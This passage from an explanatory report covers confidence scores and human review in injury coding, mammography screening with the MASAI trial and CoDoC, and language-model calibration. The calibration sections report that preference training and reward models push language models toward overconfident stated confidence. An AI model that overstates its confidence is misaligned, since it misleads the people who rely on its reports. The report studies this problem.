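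The first two digits of a code identify a broad group. The network chose the correct detailed event code 69.8% of the time and the correct broad group 86.7% of the time, so more than half of its wrong event codes were in the right group. Logistic regression beat the manual process on detailed event and source codes but scored about a point lower than the manual process on the broad groups, although a gap that small could be chance.

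### The growth of automatic coding

The Bureau expanded automatic coding over several years. According to Oh, it first used the model only to review codes that people had assigned. In the 2014 survey, the model began assigning codes itself, but only for occupation and only in 26% of cases. The Bureau's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025) gives the later shares. The last column here is the simple average of the shares for the six tasks.

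| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Part | Event | Source | Secondary source | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 2017 | 77% | 70% | 68% | 46% | 46% | 0% | 51% |
| 2018 | 86% | 94% | 93% | 59% | 74% | 0% | 68% |
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 91% | 73% | 71% | 91% | 85% |
| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 70% | 66% | 50% | 73% | 66% |
| 2021 | 81% | 95% | 91% | 95% | 94% | 93% | 92% |
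| 2022 | 83% | 95% | 95% | 93% | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| 2023 | 89% | 72% | 82% | 81% | 84% | 79% | 81% |

The automatic share fell in 2020 because of COVID-19. Bureau of Labor Statistics staff coded every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona", regardless of the model's confidence. The model had been trained on earlier injuries, so its accuracy on those didn't show how well it would code a new disease. It might have matched a COVID case to an older illness with a probability well above the threshold. The keyword rule sent whole cases to staff, including job titles the model could probably have coded, but it didn't rely on the model to detect unfamiliar cases. The Bureau later added COVID cases to the training data, and in 2021 it also moved to a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The automatic share then rose to about 92%.

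The 2023 fall in the automatic share had a different cause. Starting with that survey year, the Bureau adopted a new version of its injury classification, which covers every code except occupation. Measure had warned in 2017 that such a change might force a return to manual coding until enough newly coded cases existed. The Bureau instead converted its old training data to the new system and kept using the model. The automatic share fell for all five injury codes but rose for occupation, whose classification had not changed. This fits the explanation in the Bureau's *Supporting Statement for Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* that the conversion left it with less training data and more noise.

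The share had recovered to 84% for the 2024 survey while collection was still under way, and the Bureau expected it to return to earlier levels over the following years. The change was less abrupt than Measure had feared because, as fewer codes passed the threshold, more went to people. The shares alone don't show whether the codes above the threshold stayed as accurate as before. The Bureau can learn that only from cases that experts have coded under the new system.

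To deal with unexpected changes, Measure moved slowly, kept people involved and held back a sample of cases for continual reassessment. If staff code the held-back cases, the Bureau can compare their codes with the machine's, including for cases above the threshold. The expert-coded set can't serve this purpose because all its cases date from 2011. "Auditing the answers that no one reads" covers how large such a sample needs to be.

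### What staff still do

The model assigns 92% of the codes automatically, but people check more than the remaining 8%. The Department of Labor's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025) states that human staff validated the codes that the model assigned for 2022. Boon, Tomson and colleagues (2024), in *NLP in Practice*, likewise list human review of all predictions among the safeguards. The Bureau's threshold therefore determines whether the model or a person assigns the first code, not whether anyone checks it.

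The time saved is in the first round of coding. If every code took the same time, automating 92% of codes would save 23,000 of the original 25,000 hours. The actual saving is probably lower, because the codes left to people tend to be the difficult ones. A person must also read the whole description to fill in even one missing code. With six codes per case, the missing 8% of codes could fall in as few as 8% of cases or as many as 48%.

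In Nextgov's *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data* (2019), Measure said that staff had more time to contact companies whose responses they needed and to review the coded results. Calling an employer can add information that neither a person nor a model could get from a vague description.

How much the review catches is less certain, since a reviewer may simply accept a plausible code. The Bureau recognized a similar risk when it considered showing coders the model's suggestions. *Note to Reviewer* (Kaplan, 2021) sets out an experiment to test whether people accept suggested codes uncritically, especially when they see a high probability beside them. This risk is another reason to have staff code the held-back cases without seeing the machine's answers.

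### Accuracy, discrimination and calibration

Most of the improvement in quality came from the models' higher accuracy. In the 2017 test, either model would have made fewer errors than the manual process even if it had coded every case on its own tasks, with no threshold. The threshold improved quality further by leaving to people the cases they coded better than the models did.

In an invented example with figures close to those for occupation, the model is confident about 700 of 1,000 cases. It codes 88% of those 700 correctly, and staff code 75% correctly. On the other 300, the model gets only 45% right and staff get 53%. Staff alone would produce 684 correct codes and the model alone 751. Using the model for the 700 and staff for the 300 would produce 775, which is 91 more than staff alone. Of those 91, 67 come from the model's higher overall accuracy and 24 from dividing the work by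 confidence.

Those 24 depend on discrimination, not calibration, because the threshold search uses only the order of the probabilities. In the slides, Measure states that predicted probabilities are approximately equal to true ones but gives no ECE or other figure to support this.

Unlike the threshold search, calibration lets the Bureau estimate the number of errors among the 700 cases (about 84) without asking experts to recode any. A calibrated probability also means the same thing if next year's survey has more hard cases, so the Bureau has less need to search for a new threshold.

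The growth in automatic coding also seems to be due more to accuracy. When the Bureau switched to neural networks in 2018, the share of codes assigned automatically rose from 70% to 94% for nature of injury and from 68% to 93% for part of body. A more accurate model can give high probabilities to more codes and remain calibrated. But the Bureau may have changed its thresholds at the same time, in which case the new model doesn't account for the whole increase.

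### Favorable conditions

The work suited this approach unusually well. Every answer comes from a fixed list, so the model can assign a probability to each option and experts can mark the result right or wrong. By 2017 the Bureau's ordinary work had also produced more than 1.3 million coded cases for training. Few offices will have comparable data when they adopt a model.

A single error also does little harm. A wrong code doesn't change an injured worker's treatment or compensation. The Department of Labor's current inventory still lists the system as deployed and doesn't classify it as high-impact. The Bureau publishes only totals and rates, in which errors in opposite directions partly cancel out.

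If the model regularly misses falls, the count of falls will be too low every year until someone corrects the model, because errors in one direction don't cancel. A single model also makes the same kind of error in every state. Human coders in different regions had different habits, which made states harder to compare but kept any one habit from affecting the whole country.

The neural network is weakest on rare injuries. Measure also calculated an F1 score for each code, which combines how often the code is right when assigned with how often it is assigned when it should be. Averaging these scores gives rare codes the same weight as common ones. For events, the network averaged 44 out of 100, far below its 69.8% accuracy over all cases. The manual process averaged 32, so counts of rare accidents were even less reliable when people did all the coding.

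## Breast cancer screening with one reader or two

Many European screening programs pay for a second opinion on every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), because a missed cancer isn't offset by other errors the way mistakes in injury codes partly are in a national total. European guidelines recommend this "double reading" by two radiologists. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe Norway's procedure in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Each radiologist independently rates each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If either rates a breast 2 or higher, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

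Double reading is a fixed verification burden because a second radiologist reads every scan, however clear it looked to the first. Sweden invites about a million women to screening each year, according to Imaging Technology News. If all of them came, double reading would require two million readings. In the Swedish trial described below, double reading found 5 cancers per 1,000 women, or one for every 400 readings. Breast radiologists are scarce, and *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports that several countries find double reading difficult to sustain.

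### The MASAI trial

Kristina Lång, a radiologist at Lund University, led MASAI, a randomized trial of AI-supported screening that began in April 2021. *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), its entry in the US trial register, describes the design. Half the women had standard double reading without AI. For the other half, a program called Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which the designers expected to be about a tenth of the scans. Radiologists recalled women whose scans were in the riskiest 1% unless the alarm was obviously false. The radiologists could see the scores and the program's marks on suspicious areas.

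If a tenth of the scans get two readings and the rest get one, 100 scans need 110 readings instead of 200, a cut of 45%. The actual cut was 44%. The choice of cut-off had largely determined the saving before the trial began, but not how it would affect the number of missed cancers. The trial measured workload in readings and consensus meetings, not hours. If radiologists take longer over a scan when nobody else will read it, the saving in time is smaller.

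Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, brings together the trial's three published analyses. The full trial population was 105,934 women.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening round. Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers (screen-detected plus interval) that screening found. Specificity is the share of women without cancer who got a normal result. In an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, and the recall rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it.

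For the trial's main test, its designers decided in advance that AI-supported reading would succeed if its interval-cancer rate was no more than 20% higher than that of double reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its target fairly narrowly. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result as "Fewer missed cancer cases". The AI group did have fewer interval cancers (82 against 93), but chance could easily explain a difference of that size. Its interval cancers also included fewer large tumors (38 against 48) and fewer aggressive types (43 against 59). These differences are encouraging, but the numbers are small.

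The increase in cancers found at screening is much better established, but its value is harder to judge. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but left only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Randomization should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers to begin with, so most of the extra ones would probably have gone undetected until at least the next screening round under double reading. Finding them sooner might save lives, or it might lead to treatment for some tumors that would never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). The trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. The higher sensitivity doesn't show whether women benefited, because detecting a harmless cancer raises it as much as detecting a dangerous one. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes the more hopeful view, since most of the additional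 cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

Radiologists probably found more cancers because of the marks on the images, the risk scores and the default recall of the riskiest 1%. Removing a reader from 90% of scans can't explain the increase. MASAI tested all of these changes together and had no group with a single reader and no AI, or with readers who couldn't see the AI's output, so it can't separate their effects. An earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept its radiologists blind to the AI. It added the AI to two human readers and sent any scan above a set risk score to the consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

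The score could also do harm, because a radiologist who sees a 3 may look less carefully. Sánchez cites smaller or non-randomized studies in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. MASAI's results already include any such effect, and overall detection still rose. But the overall result could differ with less experienced readers, or as readers come to trust the program more ("How people read a model's confidence" covers this research).

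### What the 1–10 score measures

ScreenPoint Medical set the scale so that about 10% of mammograms without cancer fall in each of the ten categories, according to its summary for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reproduced in Innolitics' *Transpara 1.7.0*. The score is therefore a rank, and a 10 means that a scan looks more suspicious than about 90% of cancer-free scans. The company calls the score "calibrated", but this means only that the categories have the intended sizes, not that the score gives a probability of cancer.

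Larsen and colleagues provide the data to convert the ranks into probabilities. They ran the version of Transpara used in MASAI on 117,709 Norwegian scans from 2009 to 2018, each already read by two radiologists without AI. The last column is the total for both kinds of cancer.

| Score | Scans | Cancers found at screening | Interval cancers | Cancers per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | about 80,100 | 32 | 61 | 1.2 |
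| 8 | 12,303 | 18 | 14 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 13,334 | 45 | 35 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 11,963 | 642 | 90 | 61 |

A score of 10 out of 10 thus meant about a 6% chance of cancer, and a 9 meant 0.6%. Reading a 9 as a 90% chance would overstate the risk by a factor of 150. The score still ranks scans very well, with an AUROC of 0.91 for separating scans with cancer from scans without it.

The AI score's ability to separate scans with cancer from those without makes it possible to save second readings. Suppose a single radiologist misses a quarter of the cancers that a pair would find. A second radiologist would then find one extra cancer in about 4,500 readings of the Norwegian scans scored 1 to 9, compared with one in about 75 readings of those scored 10. Under double reading, 90% of second readings are of scans scored 1 to 9.

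Like the threshold search for injury codes, MASAI's rule used only the order of the scores, so the scores didn't need to be probabilities. But without calibrated probabilities, a program can't estimate how many cancers remain among the scans read by one reader, or calculate a cut-off from its costs. If the program screened women with twice the cancer rate, about a tenth of the scans would still go to two readers, but the rest would contain roughly twice as many cancers. Probabilities calibrated on those women would show the increase.

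Without a probability to calculate from, the MASAI trial tested one cut-off on real patients and counted the cancers. For that cut-off, the count is better evidence than a calculation from probabilities, because it includes the effect of radiologists' mistakes. But it doesn't show whether sending 5% or 20% of the scans to two readers would have been better.

A software update also weakens the link between the cut-off and the trial. The FDA (2024) cleared Transpara 2.1, which has a changed algorithm and can compare a scan with the woman's earlier ones. Larsen and colleagues ran it on the same Norwegian scans. Among the cancers found at screening, it raised 58 to a score of 10 and lowered 11 from that score, so the share scoring 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. Among the interval cancers, 23 moved up to 10 and 24 moved down from it. The number of women scoring 10 whom radiologists had recalled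 unnecessarily also rose, from 774 to 963. The new version looks better overall, but its effect on recalls and interval cancers in practice is unknown.

### Cancers among the low-risk scans

ScreenPoint Medical advertises in *Transpara® Detection* that 99.97% of scans marked low risk are free of cancer. In the Norwegian data, where low risk means a score of 1 to 7, the figure was 99.9%. But cancer is so rare in screening that a program marking every scan low risk would have been right 99.2% of the time.

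In Norway, 93 of the 937 cancers (10%) scored between 1 and 7, and radiologists had found 32 of them at screening. If nobody had read the roughly 80,000 scans with these scores, the program would have saved about 160,000 readings but missed those 32 cancers, 4% of all the cancers it found. MASAI avoided this risk by having one radiologist read every scan, but this limits the saving to half of all readings, however good the score becomes. Saving more would mean dismissing some scans without any human reading, which is the subject of *TRUST* (2026).

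The other 61 low-scoring cancers were interval cancers, which the two radiologists had not found either. Many interval cancers leave no visible trace on the earlier scan, and better confidence figures can't recover information that isn't in the image. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the scans of 119 Swiss women who later had an interval cancer and found nothing abnormal in 82 cases.

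Some interval cancers do show signs on the earlier screening scan, however. In Norway, 90 of the 200 had scored 10 on scans that the screening program had cleared. Cases like these may account for some of MASAI's extra detections.

### Learning when to defer

MASAI's rule doesn't account for how well radiologists do at each score. CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow) measures this from past cases and uses it to decide whether the AI or a clinician should judge a new one. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2023. Most of the team worked at Google or DeepMind.

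CoDoC is a small program that is added to an existing diagnostic AI without changing it. For each past case, it needs the AI's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's opinion, and the truth as established by a biopsy or later follow-up (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*). It doesn't need the images.

The first step is to fix a cut-off above which the AI's score counts as a diagnosis of disease. CoDoC then compares the AI and the clinicians at each score. Below the cut-off, the AI would clear the patient. Passing the case to a clinician therefore helps if the clinician would have caught a disease, and hurts if the clinician would have raised a false alarm. Let a be the share of all diseased patients who have that score and whom clinicians caught, and let b be the share of all healthy patients who have that score and whom clinicians wrongly flagged. Deferring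 is better when

λa > (1 − λ)b

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the importance of sensitivity relative to specificity. Above the cut-off the comparison is reversed. Deferring there helps if the clinician would have cleared a healthy patient, and hurts if the clinician would have cleared a sick one.

Suppose the past cases include 100 women with cancer and 10,000 without, and the cut-off is 0.5. At scores between 0.2 and 0.3, radiologists caught 6 cancers and raised 12 false alarms. Deferring these scans to them raises sensitivity by 6 percentage points and lowers specificity by 0.12 points, which is clearly worthwhile if the two count equally. At scores below 0.1, radiologists caught one cancer and raised 210 false alarms, so deferring raises sensitivity by 1 point and lowers specificity by 2.1. With λ at 0.5, which weights the two equally, CoDoC leaves these scans to the AI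 and misses the cancer. With λ at 0.8, which gives sensitivity more weight, it sends them to a radiologist. Choosing λ requires a judgment, which can't be derived from the data, about how many false alarms are acceptable to catch one more cancer.

Past cases often include few cancers, so the counts at any one score are unreliable. CoDoC smooths them into continuous curves and uses a separate set of cases to choose how much to smooth. A simpler method tries different cut-offs for deferral and keeps the ones that performed best, but many cut-offs tie on a small set. The two methods gave nearly identical results on large sets of past cases, but CoDoC did better on small ones.

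Usually, cases with scores in a middle band go to clinicians, and the AI decides the cases below and above it. The AI's score doesn't have to be calibrated, because past cases show how often the AI is right at each score level. They also show how often people catch errors and introduce new ones at each level, which the skip-or-check rule needs and a confidence figure can't provide.

### CoDoC's results on old scans

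Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on scans of 25,856 women from two English screening centers, taken between 2012 and 2015. Doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. This long follow-up makes every sensitivity figure lower than it would be under MASAI's definition.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
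| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC, deferring to one radiologist | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

In the third row, CoDoC matched double reading's detection with two-thirds fewer readings. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives, although the specificities in the table imply a reduction of about 21%. Deferral to a single radiologist had higher specificity than double reading, but its sensitivity was 3.2 points lower, or about 13 more missed cancers out of 414. Dvijotham and colleagues nonetheless describe it as more accurate. In their statistical tests, they counted a result as no worse if it was within five points, a generous allowance for missed cancers.

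On one set of US scans, CoDoC cut readings by 53% and raised specificity by 6.5 percentage points over a single radiologist. But the test set contained only about 30 women with cancer, so one more missed case would have lowered sensitivity by about three points.

CoDoC can help only if clinicians do better than the AI at some scores. Dvijotham and colleagues also tried it with five commercial systems that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using records of nearly 24,000 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. It reduced false positives for three of the systems. For the two strongest, even a more flexible version of CoDoC trained on the test cases gained almost nothing. An institution could run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system.

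All these results are retrospective. Dvijotham and colleagues combined opinions that radiologists had already given, assuming the radiologists would have given the same ones under CoDoC. In practice, the radiologists would know that the AI had passed the case to them, and they would see a different mix of cases. Either could change how they read the mammograms. The results of a randomized trial like MASAI include such effects.

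MASAI cut readings by 44% and still had a radiologist read every scan, whereas cutting them by two-thirds with CoDoC would leave about two-thirds of the scans with no human reader. The instructions for Transpara, one of the AI systems for reading mammograms, warn against basing decisions solely on its analysis.

Dvijotham and colleagues called for prospective studies, and Dvijotham and Cemgil wrote in 2023 that they were working with outside partners to evaluate CoDoC. When MASAI's final results came out in 2026, AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* described MASAI as the only randomized trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results, so no randomized trial of CoDoC in breast screening had reported by then.

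## How language models state their confidence, from GPT-4 to current models

The injury-coding model and the mammogram program each give a number with every case. A language model gives text, so anyone who wants a confidence figure has to decide how to get one. This is simplest for multiple-choice questions. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assign a probability to every possible next token. When the answer is a single letter, that letter's probability can serve as the model's confidence.

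OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) charts the probability that GPT-4 gave to each answer option on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, against how often that option was right. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the pretrained model, which had learned only to predict text, and 0.074 after post-training, in which OpenAI used human feedback to turn the model into an assistant.

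Post-training changed how well GPT-4's probabilities matched the results, but did not make it noticeably worse at answering. On the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried, the versions before and after post-training did equally well on average.

Someone who reads only the chosen answer could see a larger gap than 0.074, because the chart covers all four options. Suppose a model puts 94% on its chosen option and 2% on each of the others, but the chosen option is right only 80% of the time, so its gap is 0.14. Each of the others is right about 6.7% of the time, a gap of 0.047, so the average gap over all four is 0.07.

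### Why training changes calibration

Pretraining grades every next-token prediction with the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025) explain how this can make whole answers calibrated too. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on questions where it is 70% confident. Lowering its confidence to 60% would cut its average loss on those questions from 0.696 to 0.673, and a long training run should find such an easy gain. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They conjecture that pretraining finds these adjustments, and support this with partial proofs and experiments.

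Training on human preferences has a different goal. Suppose raters approve of answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time. A model that gives A with probability q earns an average reward of

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

which is highest at q = 1. The reward therefore pushes the model towards always answering A, even though A is right only 70% of the time. Developers usually limit how far this training can move a model, so the probabilities don't go all the way to 1. Stated confidence can rise as well, because the reward models that stand in for human raters tend to favor confident answers regardless of quality.

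Nakkiran and colleagues tested the explanation on three versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model. The first was only pretrained, the second was also trained to imitate example answers, still under the logarithmic score, and the third went through preference training as well. The first two were better calibrated than the third. Across more than 650 experiments with models of many sizes, nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many of the post-trained models were not, usually because they were overconfident.

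Reasoning step by step can also break calibration. The theory requires that a model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. A model can plausibly do this when asked for the capital of France, but not when it still has to work through a math problem. On grade-school math problems, pretrained models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it appeared in well under 100% of the samples. Since many newer models reason before answering, good calibration in a pretrained model is little evidence of good calibration in the product that an institution buys.

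Some of the calibration lost in preference training is easy to restore. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that a preference-trained model at Anthropic looked badly miscalibrated, but that temperature scaling with T = 2.5 largely fixed this on three sets of questions. They warned that heavier training might distort the probabilities in ways that a single temperature can't correct. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a preference-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was strongly overconfident, and that further fine-tuning improved its calibration.

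### Ways to get a confidence figure

Token probabilities work best when the answer is one of a few listed options. Kadavath and colleagues found that the largest models were well calibrated when each option had a letter, but that replacing the last option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration. In free text, the same answer can take many forms, such as "Washington" or "George Washington, the first US president", and the probability is split among them. A high probability can also reflect fluent wording. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word follows naturally from the last but the claim is false.

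The easiest alternative is to ask the model to write a percentage next to its answer. This adds only a few tokens and works without access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide.

Kadavath and colleagues instead showed the model a question with its own proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Without worked examples, this figure was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples it became reasonably calibrated. It also improved when the prompt included five of the model's own attempts, although this helped less with long answers such as computer programs. Models had more trouble judging their own answers than options people had written, partly because they tend to rate their own answers as plausible.

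Another approach is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used a version called semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread over the groups. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than token-level confidence and works with different models without retraining them.

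A developer with enough marked answers can also train a predictor of the model's accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer each question 30 times, then trained it to predict, from the question alone, the share of answers that would be right. After training on trivia questions, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia. On a different task, predicting the last word of a passage, its AUROC was 0.61 and its Brier score was 0.43, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. Adding that task and two others to the training improved the AUROC to 0.85 and the Brier score to 0.11. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues also trained models to predict whether their own answers were correct.

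| Method | Access needed | Extra cost per answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | the model's probabilities | none | unsuited to free text |
| Stated percentage | text only | a few tokens | often too high |
| "Is this answer true?" | probabilities, or repeated questions | one short call or more | favors the model's own answers |
| Agreement among samples | text only | one call per sample | misses repeated errors |
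| Semantic entropy | text only | one call per sample, plus grouping | misses repeated errors |
| Trained predictor | marked answers, usually the model's internals | little after training | unreliable on new kinds of task |

### Ten samples of one answer

Suppose a clerk asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times, each time in a new session. The ten replies are all worded differently, but seven give the answer as Canberra, two as Sydney and one as Melbourne.

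The agreement score is the share of samples that match the chosen answer, so the confidence in Canberra is 7/10 = 0.7. Semantic entropy uses the shares of all three groups:

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80

Entropy calculated after grouping the replies by meaning would be zero if all ten meant the same thing. Without grouping, the ten different wordings would give the highest possible entropy for ten samples, ln 10 = 2.30, even if every reply named Canberra.

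Entropy can also differ between cases with the same level of agreement. If half the replies name one city and the other half name a second, the entropy is 0.69. If the other half are split evenly among five other cities, it is 1.50. But entropy isn't a probability, so staff can't compare an entropy of 0.80 directly with a review threshold. They first need marked cases to find out how often answers with an entropy near 0.80 are right.

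Ten samples give only a rough estimate. If the model would name Canberra 70% of the time in the long run, it will usually do so in five to nine of the ten samples. More samples narrow the range but take more compute.

If the model names Sydney in all ten samples, agreement is 1 and semantic entropy is 0, but the answer is still wrong. Farquhar and colleagues used semantic entropy to detect "confabulations", their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the model tends to give a different answer when asked again. They describe confabulations as only a subset of the false statements models make.

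### Stated confidence in 2023

Soon after the GPT-4 report, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a preference-trained model's stated confidence could be better calibrated than its probabilities. It used trivia (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Most companies didn't reveal token probabilities, so the paper estimated each model's probabilities from ten samples. This table gives the ECE for two of the five models tested.

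| Model and questions | Ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1, TriviaQA | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.075 |
| Claude 1, SciQ | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 1, TruthfulQA | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.372 |

GPT-4's stated probabilities had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than estimates from its samples on all three datasets. Asking for four guesses, each with its own probability, often helped further, perhaps because it made the model consider alternatives. Claude 1, an early Anthropic model, gained much less, and its single-guess probabilities were worse than its sample-based estimates on two datasets. Even GPT-4's best ECE on TruthfulQA was about 0.2 when it stated confidence as a number.

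Xiong and colleagues tested similar models and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Most of the confidence levels the models stated were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, but far fewer of their answers were right. Better prompts could greatly reduce the expected calibration error (ECE) but did less to help separate right answers from wrong ones. Methods with access to the model's probabilities were only slightly better at separating them, with an AUROC of 0.605 in one comparison, against 0.522 for methods without that access.

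The two sets of results are compatible, because Tian and colleagues asked whether stated figures were better than estimated probabilities, while Xiong and colleagues also asked whether the stated figures were good enough to find mistakes. Calibration also depends on how hard the questions are. A model that always states 90% confidence has an ECE of 0.05 if it is right 85% of the time and 0.45 if it is right 45% of the time. Difficulty probably explains part of the difference between the trivia and TruthfulQA rows in the table. An institution that tests a model on easy cases could therefore find good calibration that disappears on harder ones.

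### Evidence from 2026

More recent models still have this problem. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training models to be more consistent with themselves, describes modern language models as often systematically overconfident and notes that further reinforcement learning can make their calibration worse. In Dai and Wang's 2026 test, described in the opening section, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had an ECE of 0.15. This figure is not directly comparable with GPT-4's 0.074 because Dai and Wang used stated confidence and different questions.

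Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, reported more encouraging results for discrimination. They asked models from two families the same 100 trivia questions. After they corrected mistakes in the answer key, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other. Scoring answers by their agreement with three further samples gave only 0.765 and 0.790, perhaps partly because three samples allow only four scores (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1).

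The test is small, however. The models made nine and eight errors, so moving one error from the bottom of the ranking to the top would lower the AUROC by more than 0.1. The test gives better evidence of two practical weaknesses. In six of the 17 errors, all three extra samples supported the wrong answer. And when Meyer and colleagues reworded the confidence prompt without changing its meaning, the stated confidence crossed a threshold of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of the same answers. At a similar rate, rewording alone would move 400 to 900 records into or out of the checking queue for the institution with 10,000 records. The institution should therefore keep the wording fixed once it has tested its threshold.

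A model's stated confidence also depends on whether an answer is presented as its own or the user's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares the two cases. For one group of wrong answers, models gave a confidence close to zero when the answer was presented as the user's, but up to 60% when it was presented as their own. A model might therefore express more doubt about its answer if asked in a separate session, as if someone else had written it. An institution that does this needs to calibrate the new figures separately.

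Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested whether asking a model to check its answer is worth the extra call. On a set of difficult science questions, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.56 when its confidence was the average of its token probabilities, and 0.89 when it checked its answer. On TruthfulQA, the check raised the same model's AUROC only from 0.59 to 0.67, and it lowered that of a smaller model, TinyLlama, from 0.56 to 0.36, which is worse than chance. Adding up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, which takes no extra call, was often a stronger baseline than the average.

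Calibrating a model's confidence scores is still much easier than making them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports that two open models, Qwen and Jais, were overconfident on medical questions in both languages. Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error, but Jais then gave nearly every answer a confidence close to its overall accuracy, and its AUROC stayed at or below 0.60. Qwen's best temperature differed by language, at 8.7 in English and 10.9 in Arabic, so a hospital that serves patients in both would need to fit each language separately.

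Several of these studies used small open models, whose probabilities and internals researchers can inspect. The results may not carry over to the largest commercial models, so an institution should test the model version and prompt it will use.

### Errors that a model repeats

Training a model to predict its own accuracy penalizes high confidence in wrong answers, so it should prevent confident errors. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what ten open models learned from such training. Each model answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine or arithmetic, then learned to predict, from the question and options, the probability it would assign to the correct option. The test questions came from categories outside the training set.

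Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). Afterwards the correlation was 0.73, and every model improved on every set of questions.

Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with a second quantity, the consistency of the model's answers. For a question with M options, they define it as

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options. It is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option. Suppose a model puts 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others. H is then 0.17, ln 4 is 1.39 and consistency is 0.88. If the favored option is right, the probability on the right answer is 0.97. If it is wrong, that probability is 0.01, but the consistency is still 0.88.

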